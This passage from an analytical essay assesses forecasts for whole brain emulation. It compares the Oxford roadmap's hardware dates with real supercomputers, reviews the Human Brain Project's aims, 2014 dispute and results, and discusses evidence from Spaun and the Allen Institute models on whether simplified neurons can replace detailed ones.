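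According to the roadmap, whole brain emulation is infeasible if no level above the atom has this property, because events too small for the model to represent would keep altering the ones it does represent. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that the physicist Richard Jones considers the project infeasible because a simulation would have to go down to molecules. The roadmap's table gives 2111 or 2201 as the date for emulation at the molecular level, if computers keep improving for that long.

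Whether scale separation holds may also depend on how long the model has to run. Adult brains grow some new neurons, but the process takes more than a week. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model meant to work for a few days could omit it. A model meant to keep learning for years might have to include it.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants said emulation would need levels 4 to 6, from spiking neurons to metabolites. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9, although later ones could mostly run at levels 4 or 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out.

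This is weak evidence, because Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 participants by name, including an economist and several philosophers. Even the majority's estimates run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which gives dates from 2019 to 2044 on the faster price trend or from 2042 to 2087 on the slower one. Uncertainty about the biology therefore moves the date by 25 to 45 years, far more than the arithmetic errors do.

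Participants also disagreed about what the extra detail was for. John Fiala, who proposed the scheme of levels that the report adapts, thought a model would need at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to one person's brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, internal chemistry and random events at synapses contribute to the brain's computation. Others thought even a person's individual traits would require electrophysiology.

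Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of criteria for success. Researchers would begin with a parts list, which is an inventory of the objects at some scale and how they interact, and a complete scan of one brain, then combine the two into a brain database. None of these is an emulation. A functional emulation has to produce basic kinds of brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. The next two criteria are emulating a typical brain of the species and emulating one particular individual's. Sandberg and Bostrom also list emulations that could do a person's job, have conscious experiences or be the same person as the original, but leave these aside as too hard to define or test.

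A model could meet one of these criteria and fail the next. If its synapses never changed, it might still show something like wakefulness, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect it would resemble "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new long-term memories. To test individual emulation, they propose training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. The dated table doesn't link its levels to these criteria, so it can't show how much sooner an emulation of a typical brain might arrive than one of a particular brain.

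### How the hardware dates have held up

The supercomputer dates are already badly wrong, partly because of a mistake about the budget. Sandberg and Bostrom took their starting price from Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, which works out to 10^13 FLOP/s for $1 million. From there, their formula gives 10^18 FLOP/s in 2026 and 10^22 in 2041, but the printed years, 2019 and 2033, fit a budget of $100 million. This mistake doesn't affect the commodity dates.

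A fair test has to use the same kind of arithmetic throughout. TOP500 (2026) ranks the world's fastest computers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that Sandberg and Bostrom also used. Linpack requires double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

In 2019, when $1 million was supposed to buy 10^18 FLOP/s, the world's fastest computer, Summit, could reach 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to Oak Ridge Today. That August the United States government ordered a faster machine, El Capitan, for $600 million. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019) listed an expected peak of more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and delivery in late 2022. At that price, $1 million bought about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

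In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOPS on Linpack. The Next Platform put its cost at no more than $600 million, which works out to at least 1.7 × 10^15 FLOPS per million dollars. El Capitan's price was still $600 million when it was dedicated in January 2025, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). It now scores 1.809 × 10^18 FLOPS, or about 3 × 10^15 per million dollars. The table below compares these figures with what the roadmap's formulas and its printed supercomputer dates imply.

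| Year | Commodity formula, FLOP/s for $1 million | Supercomputer formula | Printed supercomputer dates | Real machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 9.6 × 10^15 | 10^18 | about 2.5 × 10^15, for later delivery |
| 2022 | 5.3 × 10^14 | 6.2 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^18 | at least 1.7 × 10^15 |
| 2026 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 7.5 × 10^19 | about 3 × 10^15 |

By 2026, the printed supercomputer dates imply about 25,000 times too much computing speed for the money. The budget mistake accounts for a factor of 100, and slower progress accounts for most of the remaining factor of 250. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, speed per dollar rose about 300-fold in a little under 17 years, or tenfold every 6.7 years, whereas the roadmap assumed tenfold every 3.7 years. El Capitan's price dates from 2019, so a machine ordered today might deliver somewhat more speed per dollar. Adjusting for inflation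 would change these figures by less than a factor of two.

The roadmap projected that in 2022, $1 billion would buy 10^22 FLOP/s, enough to emulate a brain at the level of electrophysiology. At the Frontier supercomputer's price per FLOP/s, it would have bought about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly one six-thousandth as much.

The commodity dates have done much better. They imply that $1 billion would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2023, and Frontier passed that speed in 2022 for less. If prices keep falling at the rate between Roadrunner and El Capitan, $1 million will buy 10^18 in about 2042 and 10^22 in about 2069, almost exactly the years in the commodity column. This extrapolation uses only two machines, but the speed of the fastest computers has also grown more slowly than the roadmap assumed. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, is about 2,100 times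 faster than Roadrunner was, an average of tenfold every 5.4 years. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), it kept first place in November, when only 27 of the 500 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever.

Lower precision could bring the dates forward. TOP500 reports that LineShine reaches 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s in double precision and 7.92 × 10^18 on a benchmark that also uses lower-precision arithmetic. That 3.6-fold gain would bring the dates forward by two to four years. Chips designed for AI gain more from low precision, and a brain model might tolerate it, since rounding errors can easily be smaller than the noise in real neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that cheap graphics chips might improve on their estimates by several orders of magnitude if brain models could be adapted to run on them. But speed gains at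 lower precision don't make a forecast for double precision correct.

### What the dates leave out

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model, but their dates are only for the hardware needed to store and run the model. They could extrapolate from decades of computer prices because companies were already improving computers for other uses. Few people were working on automated scanning of whole brains or on inferring a neuron's behaviour from images, so there was no trend to extrapolate for those steps.

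Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the report wasn't really a roadmap, and that nearly everyone involved agreed. He objected that it concentrated on recording the brain's structure and neglected system identification, in which engineers treat a component as a black box, record its inputs and outputs, and find an equation that turns the inputs into the outputs.

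His example was Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Berger fitted equations that predict the spikes leaving a piece of tissue from the spikes arriving. Koene wanted to divide the whole brain into pieces small enough to model this way, which would require recording activity on a huge scale in living brains as well as mapping their wiring. He thought recording would need five to seven more years of progress before a project to emulate a fruit fly's brain became feasible. His estimate that the first emulation was 15 to 17 years away did not depend on computing power.

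Koene's approach would also let modellers vary the level of detail across the brain. Asked whether he accepted scale separation, he answered "Yes-ish". He guessed that spike timing would often be enough, with finer models in some places, for example to distinguish types of synaptic receptor. He thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein in a brain, although researchers would need to study proteins thoroughly in representative samples.

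However, an equation fitted to a black box only simulates the tissue inside it, so it may fail in situations that the recordings didn't cover, including slow changes such as learning. Modeling smaller pieces of tissue reduces this risk, but researchers then have to record from more of them.

Sandberg and Bostrom had anticipated part of Koene's objection. They called estimating a model's parameters from images "the hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting scans. One of their examples was silent synapses, which lack the working receptors to pass on a signal but look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. They proposed labelling those receptors chemically during the scan. They also suggested imaging tissue whose function is already known, to test whether that function could be recovered from the images alone. But they had no detailed plan for solving the problem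 and no date. Carboncopies, a foundation that Koene started, now hosts a group that is revising the 2008 report.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate dates for the missing steps. He randomly generated 100,000 possible futures. Each had a required level of detail (usually close to electrophysiology), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future course for computer prices, and times for developing the scanning and for learning to turn scans into working models. Emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

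Emulation arrived by 2064 in half of the futures in which it arrived at all, and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent of them. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent and hardware in 32 per cent. The median date moved five years earlier, to 2059, but the share of futures in which computers never became good enough rose from 20 to 51 per cent.

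The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the cost of computing in the model approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg's later version also includes a price curve without a floor. The estimates of how long the neuroscience will take are a bigger weakness, because Sandberg had no comparable project to base them on, and he described the inputs as his own guesses.

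How much warning people would get depends on which step comes last. If it is hardware, researchers will be able to emulate small animals years before they can emulate a human. If it is neuroscience, the field may seem to be making no progress until somebody works out how to build the first human emulation, and by then computers may already be powerful enough to run many of them.

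## What the Human Brain Project planned and delivered

In October 2010, two years after the Oxford roadmap, Markram and partners across Europe asked the European Union to fund the Human Brain Project, a much larger successor to Blue Brain. The proposal covered every level of the brain, "from genes to cognition and behavior". The partners planned to start with rats and mice, then work through cats and monkeys to humans, using what they learned from one species to model the next.

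The Human Brain Project's planners wanted as much biological detail as technically possible, but to save computing power they would model very active neurons in fine detail and quieter ones more coarsely. Even so, they expected a complete human brain to require supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of 2010.

### Why the plan included genes and proteins

The clearest reason was medical. In *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* (Scientific American, June 2012), Markram described how a mutation can cause disease by changing the proteins a cell makes, which alters the cell's shape, electrical behaviour and synapses, and eventually the activity of whole brain regions. If a model includes every link in that chain, researchers can enter a mutation and see whether the symptoms follow. They can also switch off a gene, which they can't do in a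 model whose smallest parts are neurons. The alternative is to breed special mice, which is slow and sometimes impossible because the embryos die.

Markram also wanted to use gene data to help build the model. He hoped to predict a neuron's structure and behaviour from the genes it uses, so that laboratories would not have to measure everything about every kind of cell.

Modellers who use gene data only to choose a neuron's ion channels end up with an ordinary compartment model, which needs no extra computing power to run. Simulating genes and proteins while the model runs takes far more computing power, and Markram wanted to do this mainly to study disease and drugs. Neither use implies that a machine needs genes or proteins to be intelligent.

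### A human brain by 2023

Markram's timetable was only about ten years, even though the plan included genes and proteins. The dates below come from a chart in the printed version of Markram (2012). The last column shows what Blue Brain, its successors and the Human Brain Project produced.

| Model | Neurons implied by the chart | Date on the chart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column of rat cortex | 10,000 | 2008 | refined model of 31,000 neurons, 2015 |
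| 100 columns | 1 million | 2011 | model of 4.2 million neurons, published in 2026 |
| Complete rodent brain | 100 million | 2014 | no complete model with detailed cells |
| Complete human brain | 100 billion | 2023 | no complete model with detailed cells |

The chart's title was "More Computer = More Brain", and its later dates depended on faster supercomputers. Markram calculated that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could simulate a rat's brain, with 200 million neurons, at a cellular level of detail. A human brain, with 89 billion, would need an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). Markram wrote in ERCIM News that he expected computers to reach that speed by 2018. The supercomputer Frontier reached it in 2022, four years late but before the project ended. The project had no cellular model of a human brain to run on such a machine, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle.

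Markram also wrote that a molecular simulation of the human brain would be beyond even an exascale computer. The 2023 date was therefore for a simulation at the level of cells, and he gave no date for a molecular one.

His earlier forecasts are a reason to distrust the date. He told the TED audience that a simulation of the human brain was ten years away, and three years later he said it was eleven years away.

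The official documents were more cautious. The partners wrote in their 2012 report to the European Commission that the project should create the technical basis for a new, computer-based kind of brain research. The project's 2023 closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, quotes this statement. CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, lists building six computing platforms as the first phase's task and mentions emulating the brain's "computational capabilities" only as an ultimate aim. But the project was still telling the public about a simulated brain in 2014, when EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One* described the ultimate goal as "a simulation on the scale of the human brain". People who judged the project by its grant agreement therefore had quite different expectations from those who relied on Markram's article.

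### Predicting what nobody had measured

Many neuroscientists thought ten years was much too short. Markram reported one of their main objections, that nobody could measure the connections among the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He agreed, but said the project didn't intend to measure them all. A fetus builds a brain by following rules, he said, and if researchers could find those rules, they could use them to fill in what they hadn't measured.

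The experimental data had large gaps. In a talk reported in BioMed Central's *Building the Brain*, Sean Hill, a co-director of the project, counted 2,970 possible synaptic pathways between types of neuron in one small circuit. Experimenters had characterised 22 of them. AAAS's *Big Data and the Brain*, an abstract for a 2014 talk, estimated that filling the known gaps by experiment would take decades. The project instead planned to identify which data had to be measured and predict the rest, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Thinking of the future*.

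Its work on ion channels shows how this was supposed to work. The data would fit in a table with a row for each type of neuron and a column for each property, such as its shape, its firing pattern and the activity of each ion-channel gene. Laboratories fill in some of the entries, and software searches them for patterns. It might find, for example, that neurons with a certain firing pattern usually use a certain combination of potassium-channel genes. If the pattern holds, researchers can use a neuron type's recorded firing to predict which of these genes it uses, or use its genes to predict how it fires.

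Researchers at EPFL tried this with rat neurons. According to *Data Miners Excavate Human Brain* (Gelber, 2012), they recorded the activity of 26 ion-channel genes in different types of neuron and looked for rules linking that activity to the cells' other properties. *Predictive Engineering the Membrane Composition of Neocortical Neurons*, a thesis from Blue Brain, describes a program for extracting rules about combinations of these genes. The rules predict which channels a neuron has, and Hodgkin-Huxley equations can then predict how it fires. Other rules, mostly about the shapes of neurons, predict how the neurons are connected.

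The project planned to apply the same idea across species. Researchers can't cut into healthy people's brains to record from their cells, so they would measure mice and adjust the results for humans. Markram wrote in ERCIM News that the project would model the human brain "without using invasive methods at all".

Scientists often make predictions of this kind, and some of the rules worked, but a rule can seem more general than it is. For example, testing Reimann's rule about neuron shape only on excitatory cells would not have revealed that it fails for inhibitory ones. The 22 known pathways could mislead in the same way, because experimenters hadn't chosen them at random, and connections that are easy to find and record may not be typical of the other 2,948.

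The rules about genes have another weakness: messenger RNA doesn't show how many ion channels a cell has or where they are. Inferring genes from firing is no more reliable, because different mixtures of channels can produce the same firing.

Errors also accumulate when one prediction depends on another. Suppose researchers predict a cell's channels from its genes, its firing from its channels and its effect on the circuit from its firing, and each step is right 80 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all three steps are right only 51 per cent of the time. Markram's answer was to compare the model with experiments at every stage and correct the rules when the two disagreed. This is sensible, but it can catch errors only where measurements exist, and the project most needed predictions for things nobody had measured.

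Predicting human data from mice has the same problem. In *The Human Brain Project* (2016), the project's new leaders, Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, proposed to study how the two species differ and then use "transformed versions" of the mouse data for genes, proteins and cell shapes. To learn the right transformation, they would need at least some human measurements of each kind. They would also have no mouse data to transform for types of human cell that mice lack.

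Even perfect rules would produce only a typical brain, not a copy of a particular person's. Markram wanted his models to start at an arbitrary age and learn from there.

### Why intelligent machines came last

The 2010 proposal promised "genuine intelligence for robots", to be developed mainly from the detailed brain model. Researchers would first connect detailed models to real or virtual robots and study how behaviour emerged. They would then simplify the models while keeping useful abilities, such as recognising complex patterns and pursuing goals. Finally, engineers would build the simplified circuits into chips and robots.

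The partners expected new sensors and measuring devices relatively early, and they wanted theorists to design cognitive systems from the top down while others built models from the cells up. But under their plan, the most capable machines would come only after detailed models worked.

There was a reasonable argument for this order, since nobody knew which features of the brain produce intelligence. Markram hoped to find out which were essential by taking a complete model that behaved intelligently, removing one feature at a time and seeing what was lost.

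A biologically detailed brain model has to behave intelligently before anyone can simplify it, so every gap in the biological data also delays the engineering. Engineers who can test a design by whether it performs a task don't need to wait for that data, and the project's own hardware teams had already started building chips.

These teams worked on neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates networks of neurons. SpiNNaker, which began with British funding, links large numbers of ordinary digital processors that exchange messages resembling spikes. BrainScaleS, which came from an earlier EU project, uses analogue circuits. Both machines existed before the Human Brain Project, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the official evaluation that five outside experts wrote for the European Commission. The evaluation credits the project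 mainly with writing the software that opened the machines to other researchers and with supporting their second generation.

The second version of BrainScaleS added models of dendritic branches, which the first could not have supported. Its designers thus started with a simpler neuron and added detail later, the opposite order from the 2010 proposal. A spin-off company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker's second version, and BMW and Infineon are running pilot projects with it.

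Meanwhile, companies were making rapid progress in AI, mostly using graphics chips. Pipa and colleagues observe that the project's original grant proposal never mentioned AI, although the project later took it up and designed learning rules resembling those of real neurons. By then, interest in neuromorphic chips had shifted from modelling brains towards running AI with less energy.

### The revolt of 2014 and the change of aims

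The project started on 1 October 2013, with about €55 million for its first 30 months. In a philosophical critique of the project, Haueis and Slaby describe how it excluded cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from its core. In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the European Commission to evaluate the project's management and science and to appoint an independent steering committee. More than 250 of them threatened a boycott, according to The Scientist.

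Part of their complaint was about the three directors who ran the project. Amunts and colleagues later acknowledged that critics saw too few checks on the leadership of something so large. The scientific complaint was that the project was pushing aside experiments on memory, perception and decisions. Modellers who work upward from molecules and cells need those experiments to learn what the finished brain should do, because otherwise they can't tell whether a missing detail matters.

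Markram defended the project by arguing that neuroscience already had vast amounts of data but no way to put it together. He said a model that had to fit all the data would expose contradictions and show which experiments to do next, even while much of the brain was still not understood. Blue Brain's later models were useful in roughly this way, helping to separate influences that experimenters couldn't isolate in a living animal. But this supports building detailed models of small circuits, a far smaller task than simulating a human brain by 2023.

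In March 2015 the Commission published its own review. FLAG-ERA (2015), a set of slides presented to the national agencies that help fund the project, described the review as positive and said the project had met many of its first-year goals. But The Scientist reported that the reviewers shared some of the critics' concerns. They wanted fair, transparent decision-making and clear, realistic goals for the project. They also wanted closer links between data and theory, according to a workshop report from King's College London.

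The project had meanwhile set up a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Its 27 members came from inside and outside the project, and it reported later in March. Its scientific recommendations, according to Pipa and colleagues, were that the project should choose concrete objectives it could achieve in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open some of its budget to outside groups and describe its aims faithfully to the public. The committee had in effect agreed with the critics that the project's goals were too ambitious for ten years.

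The mediators also recommended a set of complementary models at different scales, a significant change for a project that had hoped to unite everything in one model. Researchers could now choose a level of detail for each question without first deciding how much detail a model of the whole brain needed.

The project accepted the recommendations. A board replaced the three directors, and representatives of the member states later got the final say. Markram lost his place in the executive leadership. AMICOR's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), a repost of a Scientific American article, reports that his managers ordered him not to talk to the press.

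The leaders who followed said the project's primary objective was to build a European research infrastructure. They still planned large models, and FLAG-ERA (2016) lists a whole mouse brain among the project's joint ventures between scientists and engineers. But Amunts and colleagues planned to build a whole-brain mouse model using population models, which represent the average activity of many neurons. In his 2012 chart, Markram had instead scheduled a rodent brain with detailed cells for 2014. One simulation team kept the older ambition as a long-term objective. EBRAINS's *Reconstruct and simulate data-driven scaffold models of brain and brain tissue* still mentions high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse brain and "ultimately, of the human brain", without a date.

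### What the money bought

Newspapers and conference speakers gave the project's budget as €1 billion, €1.2 billion or $1.6 billion. These were planned figures that included money the European Commission didn't control. Amunts and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they expected nearly €500 million from the EU for the core project, and about the same amount for partner projects from national governments and other sources.

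The eventual total was €607 million, well below the advertised billion. Pipa and colleagues call this EU funding, but according to the project's closing report it includes contributions from partners. The money was spread over 155 institutions in 19 countries, an average of less than €4 million each over ten years. It paid for robots, medical databases, ethics and public events as well as brain models. The lack of a simulated human brain therefore doesn't show what €607 million could have achieved if spent entirely on that goal.

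A major result was the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas, which contains maps of more than 200 brain areas. Researchers made it by staining and photographing 20-micrometre-thick slices of donated brains, then reassembling the images in 3D. They combined data from several people's brains, so the atlas gives the probability that a given point belongs to a given area. It also includes BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution. Researchers can use the atlas to locate other measurements in the brain. It doesn't show which neurons connect to which, so it can't specify the connections in a cellular model.

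The project's best-known medical work, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, used much less biological detail than Markram had wanted. When drugs don't control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures begin, if they can find it. To model a patient's brain, researchers scan it with magnetic resonance imaging and estimate how strongly its regions connect. They give each region a set of equations that can produce seizure-like activity, then adjust the equations' parameters until the model matches seizures recorded by electrodes in the patient's brain. The fitted parameters suggest where the seizures start.

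This model represents a particular person's brain without individual neurons, ion channels or genes. The researchers could leave these out because they wanted to predict only how seizures start and spread between regions. In July 2024, it was not yet known whether the model improves surgery, and Pipa and colleagues were waiting for the results of a trial planned for 356 patients. They warn that the project's region-level models can't yet represent "functionally meaningful processes such as cognition".

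Another group wanted to simulate how anaesthetics change activity across the whole brain. Anaesthetics act on receptors at synapses, so the model had to account for those receptors. The researchers used equations for whole populations of neurons and included membrane conductances and receptor types in them. This let them represent the molecular properties they needed without simulating individual molecules, synapses or cells.

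The project also made some progress towards the robots described in the 2010 proposal. According to the proposal, it would be a major breakthrough if a biologically detailed model could support even simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or remembering where a reward was. The closing report describes how teams in Spain and Italy connected robots to detailed simulations of the cerebellum and hippocampus, which are involved in movement and navigation. Other teams taught robots to remember places. These were models of parts of a brain performing narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence that a complete detailed model would become generally intelligent.

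Pipa and colleagues found that the early cognitive research groups published good work but made no major breakthroughs, mainly because they failed to use the project's other resources. After the mediation, the project ended some of this work, invited new applicants and settled on four topics. The research then became much more useful to the modellers, although the panel still found studies late in the project whose connection to its aims was unclear.

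EBRAINS, an online service that grew out of the original platforms, holds most of what remains of the project. It gives researchers data, brain atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. When the project ended in September 2023, EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. The Commission granted it another €38 million to develop its services until 2026.

### What became of the original goal

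Pipa and colleagues quote the original grant proposal, which aimed to build computing infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Their executive summary names only the infrastructure as the project's specific objective. The project did well by that standard, exceeding nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. But a popular database could meet targets of that kind just as well as an accurate brain model could.

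Elsewhere in the assessment, the panel accepts that nobody fully understands the human brain and that linking its smallest parts to behaviour is at an early stage. It also argues that researchers have the information to build large cellular models but that most can't get the computing power to run one. That may be true of a model that uses rules to fill gaps in the data, but it is much less plausible for an accurate one. Blue Brain's successors were still copying about a thousand traced neurons to fill a model of 4.2 million, and a faster computer would not have revealed what the rest looked like.

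The project's 2023 closing report states the original aim more directly, as "large-scale, detailed brain simulations on future exascale supercomputers". It describes better access to computers as an important step towards that aim and says European exascale machines were expected in 2024 and 2025. It also says that researchers turned out to need data infrastructure and cloud services more critically than the largest supercomputers.

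In *In Silico*, Fairhall (2021), a neuroscientist outside the project, describes its centrepiece as building data infrastructure and expanding Blue Brain's biologically realistic model. By that description, the project delivered the infrastructure, and Blue Brain continued the modelling on a much smaller part of the brain than the 2012 article had promised.

In April 2024 Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016 to 2023, and more than 100 co-authors published a plan for the next ten years, *The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024). It proposes further large collaborations between neuroscience and computing. Medical Xpress (2024) lists its priorities as extremely detailed brain atlases, models that combine several scales, and AI and computers that borrow from neuroscience. The plan still calls for better brain models, though not exact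 replicas. It emphasises how well the models predict, and which uses in medicine and research that makes possible.

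## Whether simplified neurons can stand in for detailed ones

The Human Brain Project never found out how much detail a brain model needs, partly because it had no complete detailed model to simplify. Other researchers have studied the question on smaller systems by building models from simpler neurons and checking what those models get wrong.

### IBM's cat-scale simulation

The 2009 quarrel between Markram and IBM's Dharmendra Modha shows why such tests were needed. Modha announced at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, on 18 November that his team had simulated 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses (*The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, 2009). According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), the team said this approached the scale of a cat's brain, and they won a Gordon Bell prize for it. The prize is for advances in high-performance computing, and the simulation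 was mainly an advance in computing. Berkeley Lab, a partner in the work, reported that the runs used every node and all the memory of a supercomputer called Dawn, which helped engineers test the machine.

In his open letter a few days later, Markram called the announcement a scam. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) quotes his main technical objection, that the simulation used point neurons "missing 99.999% of the brain", with no branches and no detailed ion channels. Before the announcement, Modha had said that the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", according to the Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009).

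Markram's percentage depends on whether one measures a simulation's size or its fidelity. IBM's simulation had at least as many neurons as a cat's cortex, while Blue Brain's own model left out nearly every molecule. IBM could add neurons by buying more memory without making any of them more realistic, and Markram could add ion channels to a cell without enlarging the network.

Neither measure shows whether a network does anything that a brain does. Both models ran much slower than real time, as Scientific American pointed out, and neither had produced behaviour that could be compared with an animal's. The two sides therefore had no common test to settle the argument.

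### Spaun: behaviour from point neurons

Three years later, a group at the University of Waterloo started from behaviour instead. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) described Spaun, a network of 2.5 million point neurons. IBM's simulation had 400 times as many neurons, but Spaun could take in images of characters and write its answers with a simulated arm.

Spaun performs eight tasks. It can copy a handwritten digit in its original style, recognise digits, learn which of three choices gives the most reward, repeat a list, count, answer questions about a list, complete a pattern from examples, and solve puzzles modelled on a test of human reasoning. An experimenter selects a task by showing Spaun the letter A and a number. The same network then switches to that task without the modellers adjusting it.

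To remember a list, Spaun compresses each image into a pattern of firing that represents its appearance, then converts that into a pattern for the concept, such as "two". Each pattern stands for a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network combines the digit's vector with another vector for its place in the list, using an operation called convolution (⊗), and adds the result to its memory. After the digits 4, 7 and 2, the memory holds

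M = FOUR ⊗ P₁ + SEVEN ⊗ P₂ + TWO ⊗ P₃

To recall the third digit, the network reverses the combination with P₃. The result is close to the vector TWO, but not exact because of the other terms. The network then converts this result into arm movements.

Spaun makes mistakes similar to people's, recalling the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. When Eliasmith and colleagues ran 40 versions with randomly varied neurons, 17 of 22 average scores from a human experiment fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence intervals. Spaun recognised 94 per cent of unfamiliar handwritten digits, compared with about 98 per cent for people. On one class of reasoning puzzle, its adjusted success rate was 88 per cent, while people average 89 per cent.

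Spaun shows that a network can recognise, remember and reason, in a limited way, without simulated dendrites, genes or proteins. But its designers chose in advance what each part would compute, then used an optimisation program to find synaptic strengths that would compute it. They think a biologically plausible learning rule could have found those strengths, but they didn't build the model that way.

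Spaun's success is good evidence that point neurons can carry out these functions, but much weaker evidence that the brain carries them out in the same way, because, as Markram had argued, there are many ways to engineer a function. Spaun's human-like errors are some evidence that the brain works similarly, since the team took the four time constants that govern the model's dynamics from measurements instead of fitting them to the behaviour.

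Spaun is also a poor test of learning. Its synaptic strengths change in only one of the eight tasks, the choice between three rewards. It can't learn a completely new task, and its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9. Eliasmith's *How to Build a Brain* describes a later version with 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections that can adapt to changes in how its arm moves.

### The same piece of cortex, built twice

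A cleaner test of simplification changes the neurons but keeps the wiring the same. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute did this for the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. They built one version from compartment neurons and another from an extended kind of integrate-and-fire neuron. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets. A simulated relay station turns any image into spikes for the network.

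Billeh and colleagues found that, for the questions they studied, their detailed and simplified networks had similar distributions of firing rates. This is some of the best evidence that a network model can leave out the shapes of neurons. But the team tuned both networks to match recordings from mice, which made some agreement likely. Two networks can also have the same distribution of firing rates even if corresponding neurons respond differently.

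Even the detailed version used compartment neurons only in a central disc with a radius of 400 micrometres, about 22 per cent of the total area. Point neurons filled the ring around it, out to a radius of 845 micrometres.

Simplified and detailed neuron models differ more in what they can predict besides spikes. When current enters a dendrite at one place and leaves at another, it changes the voltage in the surrounding tissue, and electrodes can pick this up. A point neuron has no branches, so it can't produce such a signal without extra assumptions. A modeller who wants to compare a simulation with these recordings has a good reason to divide neurons into compartments.

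An earlier Allen Institute model showed a clearer loss from simplification. In 2018, *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* described the model, which had 45,000 neurons in one layer of the same area. After what its developers called extreme simplification, it still did reasonably well on many measurements but matched the experiments less closely. The developers also found that realistic responses depended critically on the rules for which neurons connect and how strongly. Even point neurons that each matched a real cell well would therefore be a poor substitute if they were wired incorrectly.

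*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* later built on the 2020 model, using the 51,978 neurons of its central disc, and showed that such a network could perform a variety of visual tasks. The network's wiring came from measured connection probabilities that fall off exponentially with distance, not from a connectome of one mouse.

Researchers at the Allen Institute have also fitted point-neuron models to thousands of mouse and human cells for which they have electrical recordings and data on gene activity and shape. In *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (2025), they proposed a way to convert a network of point neurons into a detailed one. Modellers could then start with the point-neuron version, which takes less computing power, and add detail when a question requires it. The Human Brain Project had planned to start with a detailed model and simplify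 it.

### How hard it is to imitate one neuron

Differences between individual neurons may average out in a network. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a single neuron to find out how complicated it is.

One study used a compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel. The researchers sent random spikes to synapses all over the model cell's dendrites and recorded when it fired. They then trained an artificial network to predict, from the input spikes alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

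As a check, the study first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit between its input and output was enough. The pyramidal cell was far harder to imitate, and the simplest network that worked had seven layers of 128 units each. It was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment of the recent past. The study's final version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the required depth at five to eight layers.

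The seven-layer network scored 0.991 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigns the higher probability to the one with the spike 99.1 per cent of the time. Because spikes are rare, a network can score this well and still produce many false alarms relative to the number of real spikes. In the easier test with the integrate-and-fire neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues allowed false alarms in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds. That is about two a second, roughly as often as the neuron fired, although some of these were probably real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

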